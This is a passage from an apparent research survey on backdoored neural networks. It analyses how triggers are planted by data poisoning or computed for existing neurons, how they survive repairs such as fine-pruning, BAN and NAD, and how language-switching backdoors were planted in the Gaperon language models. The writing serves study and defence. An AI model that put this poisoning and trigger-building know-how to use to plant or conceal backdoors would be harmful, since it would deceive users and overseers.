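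Gu and colleagues then tested whether these neurons contribute to the errors on triggered signs. They kept the convolutional layers and trained new final layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The resulting network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. When they multiplied the trigger neurons' input weights by 20 before this retraining, accuracy on triggered signs dropped to 45.1% and clean accuracy to 68.3%. The neurons therefore contribute to the errors. The loss of clean accuracy suggests that they are not completely inactive on clean Swedish signs, since scaling up an inactive neuron should change nothing.

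The network with the three groups of neurons had learned to give triggered signs a random wrong label. This backdoor is very unlikely to have worked like case A or case C of the worked example, because there was no single target class for the trigger to raise evidence for.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, found similar neurons in a face-recognition network that did have a single target. The network identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. They removed neurons from its last convolutional layer one at a time, starting with those least active on clean images. At first nothing changed, because these neurons responded to neither clean nor triggered images. Then the attack stopped working while clean accuracy barely changed. Clean accuracy fell only later. A speech network and a road-sign network went through roughly the same stages.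 The attacks collapsed once 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were gone.

So these backdoors used neurons that the ordinary task hardly needed, and by the earlier definition the function of those neurons is new. But the result doesn't distinguish case B from case C, because the trigger neurons could still add to the ordinary evidence for the target class in a later layer.

Kang Liu and colleagues also showed that a backdoor doesn't need separate neurons. They trained a network on clean data, removed its idle neurons and trained the rest on poisoned data. Then they put the idle neurons back as decoys. In the speech and road-sign networks, clean and triggered images now activated the same 3% to 15% of neurons in the last convolutional layer. In the face network, removing the least active neurons stopped the attack only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. Shared neurons can still fire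 at different strengths for clean and triggered images, so the trigger could have its own direction in activation space without having its own neurons.

*Marksman Backdoor* (2022) reports another exception. The attacker can make the classifier assign an image to any class, using a different, nearly invisible trigger for each. Removing idle neurons reduced clean accuracy considerably more than it reduced the attack's success, however many were removed.

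### Triggers built for existing neurons

*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Trojan attack, which starts from a neuron instead of a trigger. The attacker has a trained network, such as a public face-recognition model, but none of its training data.

The attacker first decides on the trigger's shape and position, for example a small square, and leaves its pixel values open. They then pick a neuron in a middle layer that should be easy to excite. The rule is to take the neuron t with the largest total connection to the layer before it,

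Σⱼ |W(j, t)|,

where W(j, t) is the weight from neuron j to neuron t. Next, gradient descent adjusts the pixels inside the square to minimise the squared difference between the neuron's activation and a high target value. Finally, the attacker retrains only the layers after the neuron, so that its firing leads to the chosen person. Synthetic images, computed from the network itself, stand in for the missing training data and help to preserve its normal behaviour.

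In the face network, the computed trigger raised one neuron's activation from 0 to 107. Yingqi Liu and colleagues compared this method with two alternatives.

| Trigger computed to excite | Clean accuracy | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|
| Well-connected inner neuron | 71.7% | 91.6% |
| Randomly chosen inner neuron | 57.3% | 47.4% |
| Inner neuron (second test) | 78.0% | 100% |
| Output neuron for the target person (second test) | 78.0% | 18.7% |

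The search could not excite the randomly chosen neuron at all, so the attacker had no strong existing response to use. A trigger aimed directly at the target's output neuron is an attempt at a natural backdoor, and it mostly failed on real faces. The network could already detect a suitable pattern in the square, but this detection had no strong connection to the target person until retraining added one. In the worked example, this would mean that v existed before the attack and the attacker only added the term 4v to the score.

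Yingqi Liu and colleagues had also tried this with an arbitrary logo. They stamped it on images and looked for neurons whose activations changed a lot, but the logo changed many neurons slightly and none of them much. When they strengthened the connections from the most affected neurons, the network had 65% accuracy on clean images and the trigger succeeded 64% of the time. The specialised neurons in the BadNets networks therefore probably came from poisoning, since a network that has never trained on an arbitrary patch seems to have no neuron that responds specifically to it.

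The two attacks differ mainly in how they get a detector for the trigger. BadNets has to create one, while the Trojan attack finds an existing one and creates the link from it to the target. The detector is "existing" in the sense that the neuron and its input weights were there before the attack, but a computed trigger may push the neuron far beyond the values that ordinary images produce, and clean training never determined how the network should respond to such values.

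### Replacing the readout

To help locate where backdoored networks link the trigger to the target class, Fu and colleagues kept the networks' feature-extracting layers and trained new classification layers only on clean images, without the trigger. If the new layers still assign triggered images to the attacker's class, the features of those images must already resemble those of that class. Otherwise, the attack depended on something the original classification layers had learned.

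| Trigger | Triggered images on which old and new layers agree |
|---|---|
| White box, road signs | 3.8% |
| Moving square, road signs | 2.6% |
| Photo filter, road signs | 80.8% |
| Nearly invisible pattern, CIFAR-10 | 0.2% |
| Box and circle together, CIFAR-10 | 94.3% |
| Triangle and square together, CIFAR-10 | 94.5% |

The white box, the moving square and the invisible pattern evidently relied on a readout that poisoning had shaped, as in case B. With the photo filter and the paired shapes, the feature layers had already turned the trigger into evidence for the target class, as in case A or case C. Some of the agreement may come from images on which the attack failed and both sets of layers gave the correct answer. That can't be much of it, because the filter attack succeeded about 90% of the time and the paired shapes almost always did.

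The paired-shape networks used the Network in Network architecture, whose convolutional layers do most of the classifying. The part that Fu and colleagues kept could therefore have contained much of the poisoned readout. A second test also suggests that the paired shapes did not simply imitate the target class. A detector that measured only the overall size of the features flagged more than 99% of the images with paired shapes as abnormal. It missed 98% of the images with the photo filter, so the filter is the best candidate in this set for a trigger whose features resemble ordinary ones.

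These results are evidence against a single explanation for all image backdoors. Even among road-sign networks, the attack could depend on the old classification layers or largely survive when those layers were replaced.

### A separate region of feature space

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, proposed a more general account. They argue that the features of a backdoor are orthogonal to all other features, whether the trigger is a patch or a transformation of the whole image. Let a be the list of activations in a late layer. A mask m has a 1 for each neuron involved in the backdoor and a 0 for every other neuron, and t gives the values that the involved neurons take on triggered images. On this account, triggered images lie in the set

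H = { a : m ⊙ a = m ⊙ t },

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The condition fixes the backdoor's neurons and lets all the others vary freely. Wang and colleagues call H a hyperplane, although it has fewer dimensions than an ordinary hyperplane if the mask contains more than one neuron.

They reason that changing a picture's content must leave the backdoor's features alone, because the trigger works whatever the content is. This doesn't quite follow, because a trigger can also override the content by pushing strongly enough along a direction they share. In case A, the trigger works on every ordinary input by adding to u, the network's usual evidence for the class.

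Wang and colleagues plotted the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 classifiers with six kinds of backdoor. Two axes showed the main ways clean CIFAR-10 images differ from one another. The third showed the combined activation of the 3% of neurons that mattered most to the backdoor. Most triggered images had similar values on the third axis, and clean images did not. But because Wang and colleagues chose these neurons for their importance to the backdoor, the plot was likely to show some separation anyway.

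Their intervention is better evidence. They searched each network for a mask m and a trigger that fitted the account, then reversed the sign of the activations in the mask. Attack success fell to 0.26% on average, while clean accuracy barely changed. If those neurons had also carried most of the evidence for the target class, reversing them should have damaged the network's recognition of that class. With ten classes, that damage would lower average accuracy by up to ten points, so the small change rules out the worst damage.

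### One direction in a vision transformer

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into squares and represents each one by a token, which is a list of numbers. An additional summary token collects information from the whole image, and the network uses it to compute its answer. Each layer adds its output to the tokens' current values, so all layers share one space, called the residual stream. Features in this space don't have to correspond to single neurons, so *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) looked for a direction that represents the trigger.

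They took clean images x and made a triggered copy x′ of each. The trigger direction at layer l is the average difference between their activations:

r(l) = average of [ x′(l) − x(l) ].

Averaging over many pictures cancels much of what is specific to each one and keeps the shift that the trigger usually causes. The method comes from Arditi's group, who found a single direction that controls whether language models refuse requests. It requires knowing the trigger, so Karayalçin and colleagues present it as a way to study backdoors and not as a defence.

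To test whether the backdoor needs the direction, they edited the network's weights. If r is the direction scaled to length 1 and W is a matrix that writes to the residual stream, the new matrix is

W_new = W − r rᵀ W.

For example, let r = (0.6, 0.8) and suppose a layer would write (2, 1). The part along r has length 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2r leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to r. Karayalçin and colleagues made this change to the initial embedding layer and to the output weights of every attention and feed-forward block, so these weights could no longer write along r. They took r from the layer where its effect in steering tests increased most from the previous layer.

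The models were public 12-block networks that others had trained on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They included seven kinds of trigger, though not every kind on every dataset. The table covers the 33 models in which the attack originally worked at least 90% of the time.

| Dataset | Models | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after | Triggered images classified correctly, before → after |
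|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% → 0.3% | 95.4% → 93.9% | 2.3% → 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% → 15.9% | 78.6% → 78.0% | 2.6% → 51.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0% → 1.3% | 70.7% → 70.4% | 0.8% → 56.4% |
| All | 33 | 97.7% → 6.7% | 82.8% → 82.0% | 2.1% → 64.7% |

The network usually went back to predicting the correct class, not just any class other than the attacker's, so the evidence for the original object was still there. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from the trigger itself, which distorts the image.

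The average for CIFAR-100 is worse because of Blended, the faint picture of Hello Kitty. With 5% poisoning, its success rate fell only from 99.5% to 53.9%. The success rate of every other kind of attack fell below 5%. The Hello Kitty picture covers the whole image, so each token contains a different piece of it and the network may need several detectors. A single direction could easily miss some of them. But the same edit removed the Blended backdoor from the CIFAR-10 models, so the size of the trigger can't be the whole explanation.

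Karayalçin and colleagues also steered the networks without changing their weights. Adding the direction to all tokens made the networks assign 93.7% of clean images to the target class, compared with 67.6% for the summary token alone. Subtracting it from all tokens restored the correct answer for 53.8% of triggered images, compared with 21.3% for the summary token alone. The researchers did not tune the steering strength or steer several layers at once, so better results are probably possible. The weight edit is still the stronger evidence that the trigger uses the direction, because steering can also work along a direction the trigger doesn't use.

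### When the signal reaches the summary token

Karayalçin and colleagues estimated where the trigger signal enters the summary token by steering at different layers. Adding the direction to that token in the earliest layers generally had no effect. The effect then rose sharply over two or three layers, and which layers these were depended on the trigger.

The rise came earlier for WaNet's warping, SSBA's faint patterns and BPP's slight coarsening of the colours than for fixed patterns such as patches. For SSBA, it came around layer 5 or 6 on all three datasets. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that the network can detect these small, distributed changes in each token separately, while a fixed pattern requires detectors tied to particular positions.

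Steering all tokens, by contrast, worked from the earliest layers for patches and Blended, because the combined direction puts each piece of the pattern in the right place. Adding the difference between two sets of early activations is close to pasting the trigger into the image, so this result doesn't mean that the network had already detected the trigger in those layers. The later layers can still do all the detecting. For triggers that vary from image to image, one fixed difference was less effective in the early layers.

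Karayalçin and colleagues found the same order in two other transformers, DeiT-S and Swin-S, which they fine-tuned on poisoned Tiny ImageNet. The BadNets patch affected the summary token only in the last few layers, while WaNet affected it from about the middle layers onward. Swin-S has no summary token, so they used the average of its tokens. The type of trigger therefore seems to influence the route through the network more than the dataset or the poisoning rate does.

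### What the direction contains

A difference between averages contains everything that the trigger changes. In a late layer, this can include the target-class evidence that the trigger has already produced, so the difference does not by itself show that the trigger has its own feature, separate from those of the ordinary task. The same problem arises in the worked example if a researcher computes the average difference in a layer that contains both u and v, then removes that direction.

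| Case | Change caused by the trigger, (u, v) | Triggered input, score after removal | True member, score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.5, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| B | (0, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| C | (1.5, 1) | −1 | −0.38 |

The attack fails in all three cases, so we can learn little from its failure about what the direction represents. The last column is more informative. In case C, the direction is a mixture of u and v, and removing it takes away about 69% of a true member's u, enough to make the classifier reject that member.

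Average accuracy is a poor measure of this damage when there are many classes. A CIFAR-100 network could stop recognising the target class entirely and lose only about one point of accuracy. The appendix to Karayalçin and colleagues' paper lists recall for each model without defining it. This is almost certainly the share of clean target-class images that the network still recognises, because the values are whole percentages on CIFAR-100, which has 100 test images per class, and even-numbered percentages on Tiny ImageNet, which has 50. The following figures are for CIFAR-100 with 5% poisoning and include two models whose attacks were too weak for the main average.

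| Trigger | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after | Target-class recall, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 78.7% → 0.0% | 81.5% → 81.8% | 91% → 70% |
| Blended | 99.5% → 53.9% | 82.5% → 81.9% | 92% → 81% |
| SSBA | 98.0% → 0.1% | 82.3% → 82.8% | 89% → 74% |
| BPP | 98.2% → 0.0% | 71.9% → 71.7% | 73% → 38% |
| WaNet | 75.8% → 0.0% | 71.4% → 70.9% | 75% → 14% |
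| TrojanNN | 99.7% → 0.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% | 90% → 0% |

TrojanNN is the benchmark's version of the attack that computes a trigger for existing neurons. After the edit, this network recognised no images from the target class, as expected in cases A and C. The patch and SSBA models kept most of their ability to recognise the class, which is consistent with a more separate direction. Some of the loss may come from removing a general bias towards the target class, which would lower recall even if the network's real evidence for the class stayed intact. The WaNet model may have had such a bias, since more than half of the clean images it assigned to the target class before the edit belonged to other classes.

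The amount of overlap also varies between datasets. On Tiny ImageNet with 10% poisoning, recall fell only from 92% to 88% for TrojanNN and from 94% to 90% for SSBA, but from 94% to 70% for WaNet. On CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points. The target class makes up a tenth of the test images, so its recall can't have fallen by more than about 15 points on average unless other classes improved. The removed direction is therefore largely separate from the target class in many of these models, but clearly overlaps with it in some others.

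The models' weights may partly explain why WaNet and BPP overlap with the target class. Karayalçin and colleagues compared the directions in which the early layers can write with the direction that the final classifier uses to detect each class. In the WaNet and BPP models, the early layers' weights aligned unusually well with the target class's direction, so these backdoors may send their signal along a direction that the network also uses to recognise real members of the class. The TrojanNN models showed no such pattern, so their overlap on CIFAR-100 needs a different explanation. Their direction may have come from a late layer, where the network had already converted the trigger into evidence for the target class. Karayalçin and colleagues warn that subtracting a late direction might just prevent the model from ever choosing the target class.

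*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) computed the same kind of average difference in two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19. Multiplying it by the final layer's weights gave the target class a large positive score and the other classes little. This is a reason not to treat an average difference from a late layer as a pure trigger detector, but it doesn't show that the backdoor uses the network's ordinary evidence for the target class. The final layer only computes weighted sums, so even a completely separate signal, like v in case B, has to raise the target's score there.

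To help distinguish a trigger detector from the evidence it produces for the target class, a researcher could compute a direction for that class from clean images, remove that component from the trigger direction, and test whether the remainder still controls the attack. This test would not show whether the detector was new.

Karayalçin and colleagues computed their directions only in backdoored models, so a comparison with a clean model is still needed to tell whether poisoning created them. In a clean transformer, the same trigger would also produce an average difference in activations, because it changes the pixels. Adding that difference would probably not send images to the target class, because most planted triggers don't do so before poisoning. But if the difference closely matched the direction in the backdoored model, poisoning might only have connected an existing response to a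 new output. DeiT-S and Swin-S would be convenient models to test, because they started from pretrained weights and had only 5 epochs of poisoned training for the patch and 20 for WaNet.

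## What else activates a backdoor

Researchers can also study a trigger detector by changing the trigger and recording what still activates the backdoor. If poisoning built a narrow detector for one pattern, only close copies of that pattern should work. If the backdoor works through a broad region of feature space, such as the one occupied by ordinary members of the target class, many unrelated patterns should activate it.

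A narrow response suggests that the network learned something new, because a clean network is unlikely to have a detector for one arbitrary pattern in one place. A broad response is harder to interpret. In case B of the worked example, the whole backdoor is new, but v could still respond to a hundred patterns besides the trigger.

### Moving and altering the trigger

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) found in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* that small changes to a trigger can stop it from activating a backdoor. A three-by-three-pixel black-and-grey square in the corner of CIFAR-10 images worked every time in its original place, but less than half the time after a shift of two or three pixels. Darkening its grey pixels made it much less effective, while brightening them had no effect. In another test, mirroring the whole image cut the success rate of a black-and-white square from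 100% to about 1%. A symmetrical trigger still worked after mirroring, but its success rate fell below 5% when the researchers shrank the image by four pixels and placed it at a random position on a blank background.

They also traced which parts of the network contributed most to each prediction. After a transformation that disabled the trigger, much the same parts contributed to the prediction for the triggered image as for a clean one. This suggests that the network hardly detected the displaced trigger.

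The sensitivity to position probably comes from the training data. Li and colleagues cropped the training images at random before adding the square, so it sat in the same place in every poisoned image. When they instead flipped and shrank the poisoned images at random during training, the square worked at least 98% of the time after the same transformations. The new backdoor also worked on photographs of printed images, where the original had failed.

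### New patches that work as well as the original

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, found that a much broader range of patterns can activate a backdoor. Without using the original trigger or the training data, they examined adversarial examples for a smoothed version of each classifier, which averages its answers over many noisy copies of an image. The examples often contained blotches in colours similar to the trigger's. Patches based on these blotches also worked on other images, and worked better than the original triggers. The table shows the results for ImageNet classifiers with five classes.

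| Backdoor | Original trigger | New patch | Random crop of an adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.6% | 89.2% | 11.0% |
| Hidden Trigger | 74.6% | 82.3% | 14.3% |
| Clean-label | 59.0% | 67.9% | 18.0% |

Some of the new patches looked nothing like the trigger. In a classifier that distinguished pandas from aeroplanes, a black-and-white trigger worked 76% of the time, while two noisy patches worked 89% and 83%.

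Tao and colleagues' natural backdoors show that patches can fool clean networks too, so this result needs a comparison with clean networks. Sun and colleagues made that comparison in a study with 15 people who knew basic machine learning. Five of them used the smoothing method to make patches for classifiers from the TrojAI competition. The patches worked 97% of the time on poisoned classifiers and 6% of the time on clean ones. They therefore exploit something that poisoning added, even if a more thorough search could also have found patches for the clean classifiers.

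The way Sun and colleagues trained the BadNets and Hidden Trigger backdoors helps explain why other patches also activate them. They started with a network trained on ImageNet and retrained only its final layer, so the trigger could only work through features the network already had. Any other patch that activated those features strongly enough should work too. This breadth is what the original inference predicts, but Sun and colleagues did not compare these backdoors with ones in otherwise identical networks where poisoning could change every layer. They also placed the trigger at random positions, which would itself encourage a broader response.

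### Where adversarial examples land

An untargeted adversarial attack searches for a small change to an input that makes the network assign it to any wrong class. If a backdoor makes its target class easy to reach with small changes, these attacks should often produce that class.

Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, found that a backdoored network tends to classify adversarial examples as the backdoor's target class. On a poisoned CIFAR-10 network, more than 40% of the adversarial examples were classified this way, while on a clean network they were spread almost evenly over the classes. When the researchers changed the target class, the adversarial examples shifted to the new target. The pattern held for several kinds of trigger and three datasets. It also appeared when the trigger made the network label each class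 as the next one in the list, so it can't be explained by a single class that adversarial examples tend to fall into anyway.

Niu and colleagues then compared activations just before the final layer. For the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, the average distance between adversarial and triggered images was 0.97, compared with 2.09 between adversarial examples for the poisoned network and those for the clean network. They infer that adversarial and triggered images activate the same neurons. But two images that a network assigns to the same class usually have similar activations in that layer. A better comparison would be the distance from the adversarial examples to real members of the target class.

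They also prove a theorem for a linear classifier with K classes. Let ℓ be the number of poisoned images, P the trigger and τ the margin by which the classifier gets clean images right. Under their conditions, the share of an adversarial change's length that lies along P is at least

(√2 − 1)a / √[ (√2 − 1)²a² + (a + b)² ],

where a = ℓ‖P‖² and b = √2K/(e^τ + K). Niu and colleagues conclude that the change is very similar to the trigger. However, even when a is very large, the guaranteed share is only about 0.38, which allows an angle of 67.5° between the two.

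The theorem assumes that clean images leave some input directions unused, as in Manoj and Blum's linear example. The backdoor in that example is entirely new, yet an adversarial attack could still exploit it. Adversarial examples that the network assigns to the target class are therefore evidence that the backdoor is easy to reach, but not that it reuses features the network already had.

Niu and colleagues' retraining experiment is more direct evidence of a shared mechanism. They retrained a poisoned network on its own adversarial examples, correctly labeled, and then did some training on clean images. With ten ImageNet classes, this cut the BadNets patch's success rate from 99% to 1.7%, while retraining on clean images alone left it at 96%. Learning to resist the adversarial examples evidently weakened the network's response to the trigger, even though the trigger was not deliberately included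 in them. The retraining also lowered accuracy on clean images from 97% to 93%, and a more general disruption of the network might account for some of the effect.

Abad and colleagues found the opposite in their CIFAR-10 networks. Under untargeted attacks, the target class was among the least common wrong answers, and for WaNet it received only 1% of the adversarial examples. The researchers suggest that the attacks cross the nearest class boundary and that the backdoor's region is not nearby for most images. Abad and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks, and their ResNet-18 models reached about 79% clean accuracy, compared with about 95% for Niu and colleagues' networks. Neither group tested whether the differences between their networks explain the disagreement.

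### Alternative triggers after a repair

Abad and colleagues argue that removing a trigger can leave its backdoor in place. They planted BadNets, Blended, WaNet and Input-Aware backdoors in ResNet-18 and VGG-19 networks, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. (Input-Aware generates a different trigger for each image.) They looked for alternative triggers, meaning other changes to an image that activate the same backdoor.

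Their search uses the backdoor direction, the average change that the original trigger makes to the network's features. They tested this direction by moving the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along it. The average probability of the target class rose from 7% to about 90% at 0.6 of the distance that the trigger produces, and to nearly 100% at the full distance. The search adjusts an image's pixels to raise both the target class's score and the movement along this direction. It changes each pixel by no more than a fixed budget, which is at most 32.

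Before any repair, the search with this largest budget succeeded on 92% to 100% of CIFAR-10 images. The ResNet-18 networks were then repaired with one of two methods, BAN or NAD. BAN retrains a network while adding adversarial noise to its neurons, and NAD trains it to imitate the attention maps of a clean network.

| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative after NAD |
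|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 12% | 81% | 9% | 63% |
| Blended | 9% | 87% | 8% | 79% |
| WaNet | 9% | 82% | 10% | 68% |
| Input-Aware | 21% | 74% | 10% | 85% |

In their introduction, Abad and colleagues give a success rate above 90% after defences, higher than any result in this table. That figure may refer to their third defence, which retrains the network on correctly labelled images containing the original trigger. They report that this reduced the success rates of most original triggers to near chance, while alternative triggers often remained highly effective.

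They explain the existence of alternative triggers as follows. Let d be the backdoor direction, scaled to length 1, and let d_x be the change that the trigger makes to the features of image x. The target class's score then changes by

v(d · d_x) + r,

where v is the weight that the final layer gives to d for the target class, and r is the contribution of the rest of d_x, which they expect to be small. Any other change to the pixels that moves the features far enough along d should also raise the score. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and these networks reduce it to 512 features, so many different pixel changes must have the same effect. For very small changes, at least 2,560 independent directions in pixel space leave the features essentially unchanged.

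Abad and colleagues call this argument a proof in their abstract and an interpretation in the main text. "Interpretation" is more accurate. The argument makes alternative triggers plausible, but it applies equally to any feature of any network that compresses its input, including a clean network's features for cats.

They also assume that the trigger is robust, meaning that most small random changes to a triggered image leave it in the target class. Even a faint trigger can meet this condition. Subtracting the trigger is itself a small change, but random changes rarely come close to doing that. In 3,072 dimensions, a random change of the same length as the trigger typically moves the image along the trigger's direction by only about 2% of that length. The assumption is therefore much weaker than Ilyas and colleagues' definition of stability, which considers the worst allowed change.

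### Backdoor or ordinary vulnerability?

An ordinary targeted attack, which tries only to raise the target class's score, did at least as well as the search guided by the backdoor direction. With the largest budget, it matched or beat the guided search in all 12 combinations of dataset and backdoor for ResNet-18. On Tiny ImageNet with the BadNets patch, for example, it succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 89% for the guided search.

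Abad and colleagues take this as a sign that alternative triggers are common. But clean networks are also vulnerable to targeted attacks, which Ilyas and colleagues used to make their mislabelled dataset. Abad and colleagues show that the original triggers have no effect on clean networks, but they do not report targeted attacks on those networks, so we can't tell from their success rates how much of the vulnerability comes from the backdoor.

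With a smaller change budget of 8, the ordinary targeted attack succeeded on 97% to 99% of CIFAR-10 images for the BadNets, Blended and WaNet backdoors, but on only 22% for Input-Aware. Poisoning could have made the first three networks more vulnerable, or the Input-Aware training could have made the fourth more resistant. Testing the attack on a clean network would help decide between these explanations.

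Similar movement along the backdoor direction is not enough either. Moving features in that direction raises the target class's score, so a change that makes the network choose this class will often move them that way. Abad and colleagues at one point define the backdoor region as all features that the final layer assigns to the target class, which includes real members of the class and every successful adversarial example targeting it.

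Several controls could show whether alternative triggers work because of the backdoor or because of the network's ordinary vulnerability. Researchers could measure ordinary vulnerability by running the same attack on a clean network that had been through the same repair. They could also attack the poisoned network towards other classes to see whether the backdoor's target class is unusually easy to reach. A third control would be to remove the part of the backdoor direction that is separate from the ordinary evidence for the target class. If alternative triggers then failed, but the network still recognised the class and remained vulnerable to attacks towards other classes, the backdoor would be the better explanation.

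Abad and colleagues also compute their alternative triggers separately for each image, and they acknowledge that a single change that worked across many images and models would be stronger evidence. Sun and colleagues' patches worked across images and almost never worked on clean classifiers, so they are better evidence that a backdoor can respond to more than its original trigger.

### Adversarial changes inside a vision transformer

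Karayalçin and colleagues tested whether adversarial changes use the trigger direction they had found in vision transformers. They attacked clean images with a budget of 8 and recorded how each attack changed the summary token's activations. They then computed the cosine similarity between this change and the trigger direction. The similarity is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

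The table gives results for networks with 5% poisoning. The shares are calculated from counts over 3,200 images per network. The similarities are averages over the CIFAR-100 examples that reached the target class.

| Trigger | Reached target, CIFAR-10 | Reached target, CIFAR-100 | Similarity, layer 6 | Similarity, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 15% | 5% | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Blended | 18% | 0.2% | 0.08 | 0.46 |
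| TrojanNN | 20% | 0.8% | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| WaNet | 35% | 2% | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| BPP | 59% | 31% | 0.77 | 0.87 |

On CIFAR-10, the share of adversarial examples that reached the target class was higher for every trigger than the roughly 10% expected from an even spread, but for most triggers it was far below the 40% that Niu and colleagues found. Karayalçin and colleagues conclude that the effect is largely limited to datasets with few classes. However, the number of classes doesn't fully explain the results. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, 70% of the adversarial examples for one SSBA network reached the target class, while on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, at most a few in 3,200 did so with SSBA.

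The similarities show a clearer difference between triggers. For the BadNets patch, adversarial examples that reached the target class were no closer to the trigger direction in layer 6 than other adversarial examples. They were closer only near the output, where the network had already turned the change in the input into evidence for the target class. These examples therefore seem to have reached the class mostly without using the patch's detector.

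For WaNet and BPP, the similarity was high from the middle layers on. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that small adversarial changes can exploit subtle triggers but cannot imitate a visible patch. This fits the earlier evidence on stable and fragile triggers. But the WaNet and BPP directions also overlapped with the network's ordinary evidence for the target class, so an adversarial change could resemble them without using a separate trigger detector.

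They also attacked images that already carried a trigger. On CIFAR-100, the attack returned between about a fifth and a half of these images to their original class. In the later layers, it pushed activations strongly against the trigger direction, often with a similarity below −0.5, even when the image ended up in some other class. The attack thus reversed the trigger's signal, but this does not show that it disabled the detector itself, because any escape from the target class has to reduce the evidence for that class.

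### Training changes how selective a backdoor is

Suppose a trigger consists of four pixels that are all switched on. If every training image has either none or all of these pixels on, a detector that fires when at least two are on fits the data perfectly, but it also fires on 10 patterns other than the trigger, out of 16 possible patterns. If the training data also include correctly labelled images with three of the pixels on, the detector has to require all four, so it fires only on the trigger. Both detectors are new, and how selective they are depends on the training images that contain part of the trigger.

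*BELT* did much the same with real networks. To stop the backdoor from responding to approximate copies of the trigger, it added images to the training data that had an incomplete trigger but kept their correct label, alongside the usual poisoned images.

To measure the effect, *BELT* defines exclusivity. Let δ_max be the largest change to the trigger under which the backdoor still responds, as estimated by a search, and let δ_b be the largest change that the allowed pixel values permit. Exclusivity is

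1 − (‖δ_max‖ / ‖δ_b‖)^(R√N),

where R is the range of allowed pixel values and N is the number of pixels in the trigger. A score of 0% means that even the largest possible change leaves the backdoor working, while a score near 100% means that it responds to little besides the original trigger.

| Trigger, CIFAR-10 | Success, before → after | Exclusivity, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100% → 100% | 0% → 85% |
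| Blended | 99.8% → 98.5% | 1% → 16% |
| Input-Aware | 99.9% → 97.0% | 6% → 30% |
| SSBA | 99.0% → 97.6% | 22% → 24% |

The *BELT* search changed a patch's pixels but kept the patch in place, whereas the most damaging changes Li and colleagues tested moved it. The patch's initial score of 0% is compatible with their finding that small changes disable a patch, because a backdoor can respond to many different patterns in the right corner without responding to the correct pattern a few pixels away.

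The exclusivity score also exaggerates the improvement for the patch. In a separate test, the largest change to the trigger that left the backdoor working fell from 7.76 to 6.68, a reduction of only 14%. The score raises the ratio to a power, which turns this reduction into a large increase in exclusivity. The score is also based on the largest change that the search finds, so it doesn't measure what share of altered triggers work.

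The added examples still made the backdoor harder to remove. MOTH, a repair method that trains a network against reconstructed triggers, reduced the ordinary patch's success to 32%. When the network had also learned to ignore incomplete triggers, the patch still succeeded 99% of the time after the repair. Li and colleagues had made a backdoor respond more broadly by varying its trigger during training, while *BELT* made one respond more narrowly by adding incomplete triggers. The original trigger kept working almost every time in both cases, so researchers can't tell much from a backdoor's selectivity about whether its features are new or reused unless they also know what the network learned to ignore during training.

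## A language-switching trigger traced through a language model

Studies of image classifiers usually test a backdoor at one or two points in the network. In language models, researchers at Inria, a French public research institute, have traced one kind of backdoor from the trigger's words to the model's output. Their three studies from 2026 use different methods on the same models, and the main claims appear to contradict each other. In one study the trigger takes over the model's language components, while in another its signal bypasses the model's usual representation of language.

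### The Gaperon models

Godey, Antoun and colleagues trained language models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), mainly in English and French (*Gaperon*, 2025). They planted two harmless backdoors for other researchers to study, each triggered by three Latin words. According to *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" switches the output from English to French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" switches it from English to German.

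Each poisoned document begins in English and switches to the target language after the trigger, which often appears mid-sentence. Godey and colleagues used 25,600 such documents for each trigger, about a hundred times the 250 that *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found were enough to plant a backdoor reliably. Each model trained on each poisoned document once. Godey and colleagues then tested the triggers on 1,000 new English documents.

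| Model | French trigger succeeds | German trigger succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8B | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24B | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The German results are striking because German makes up less than 1% of the training text, according to Antoun and colleagues.

### How ordinary models choose a language

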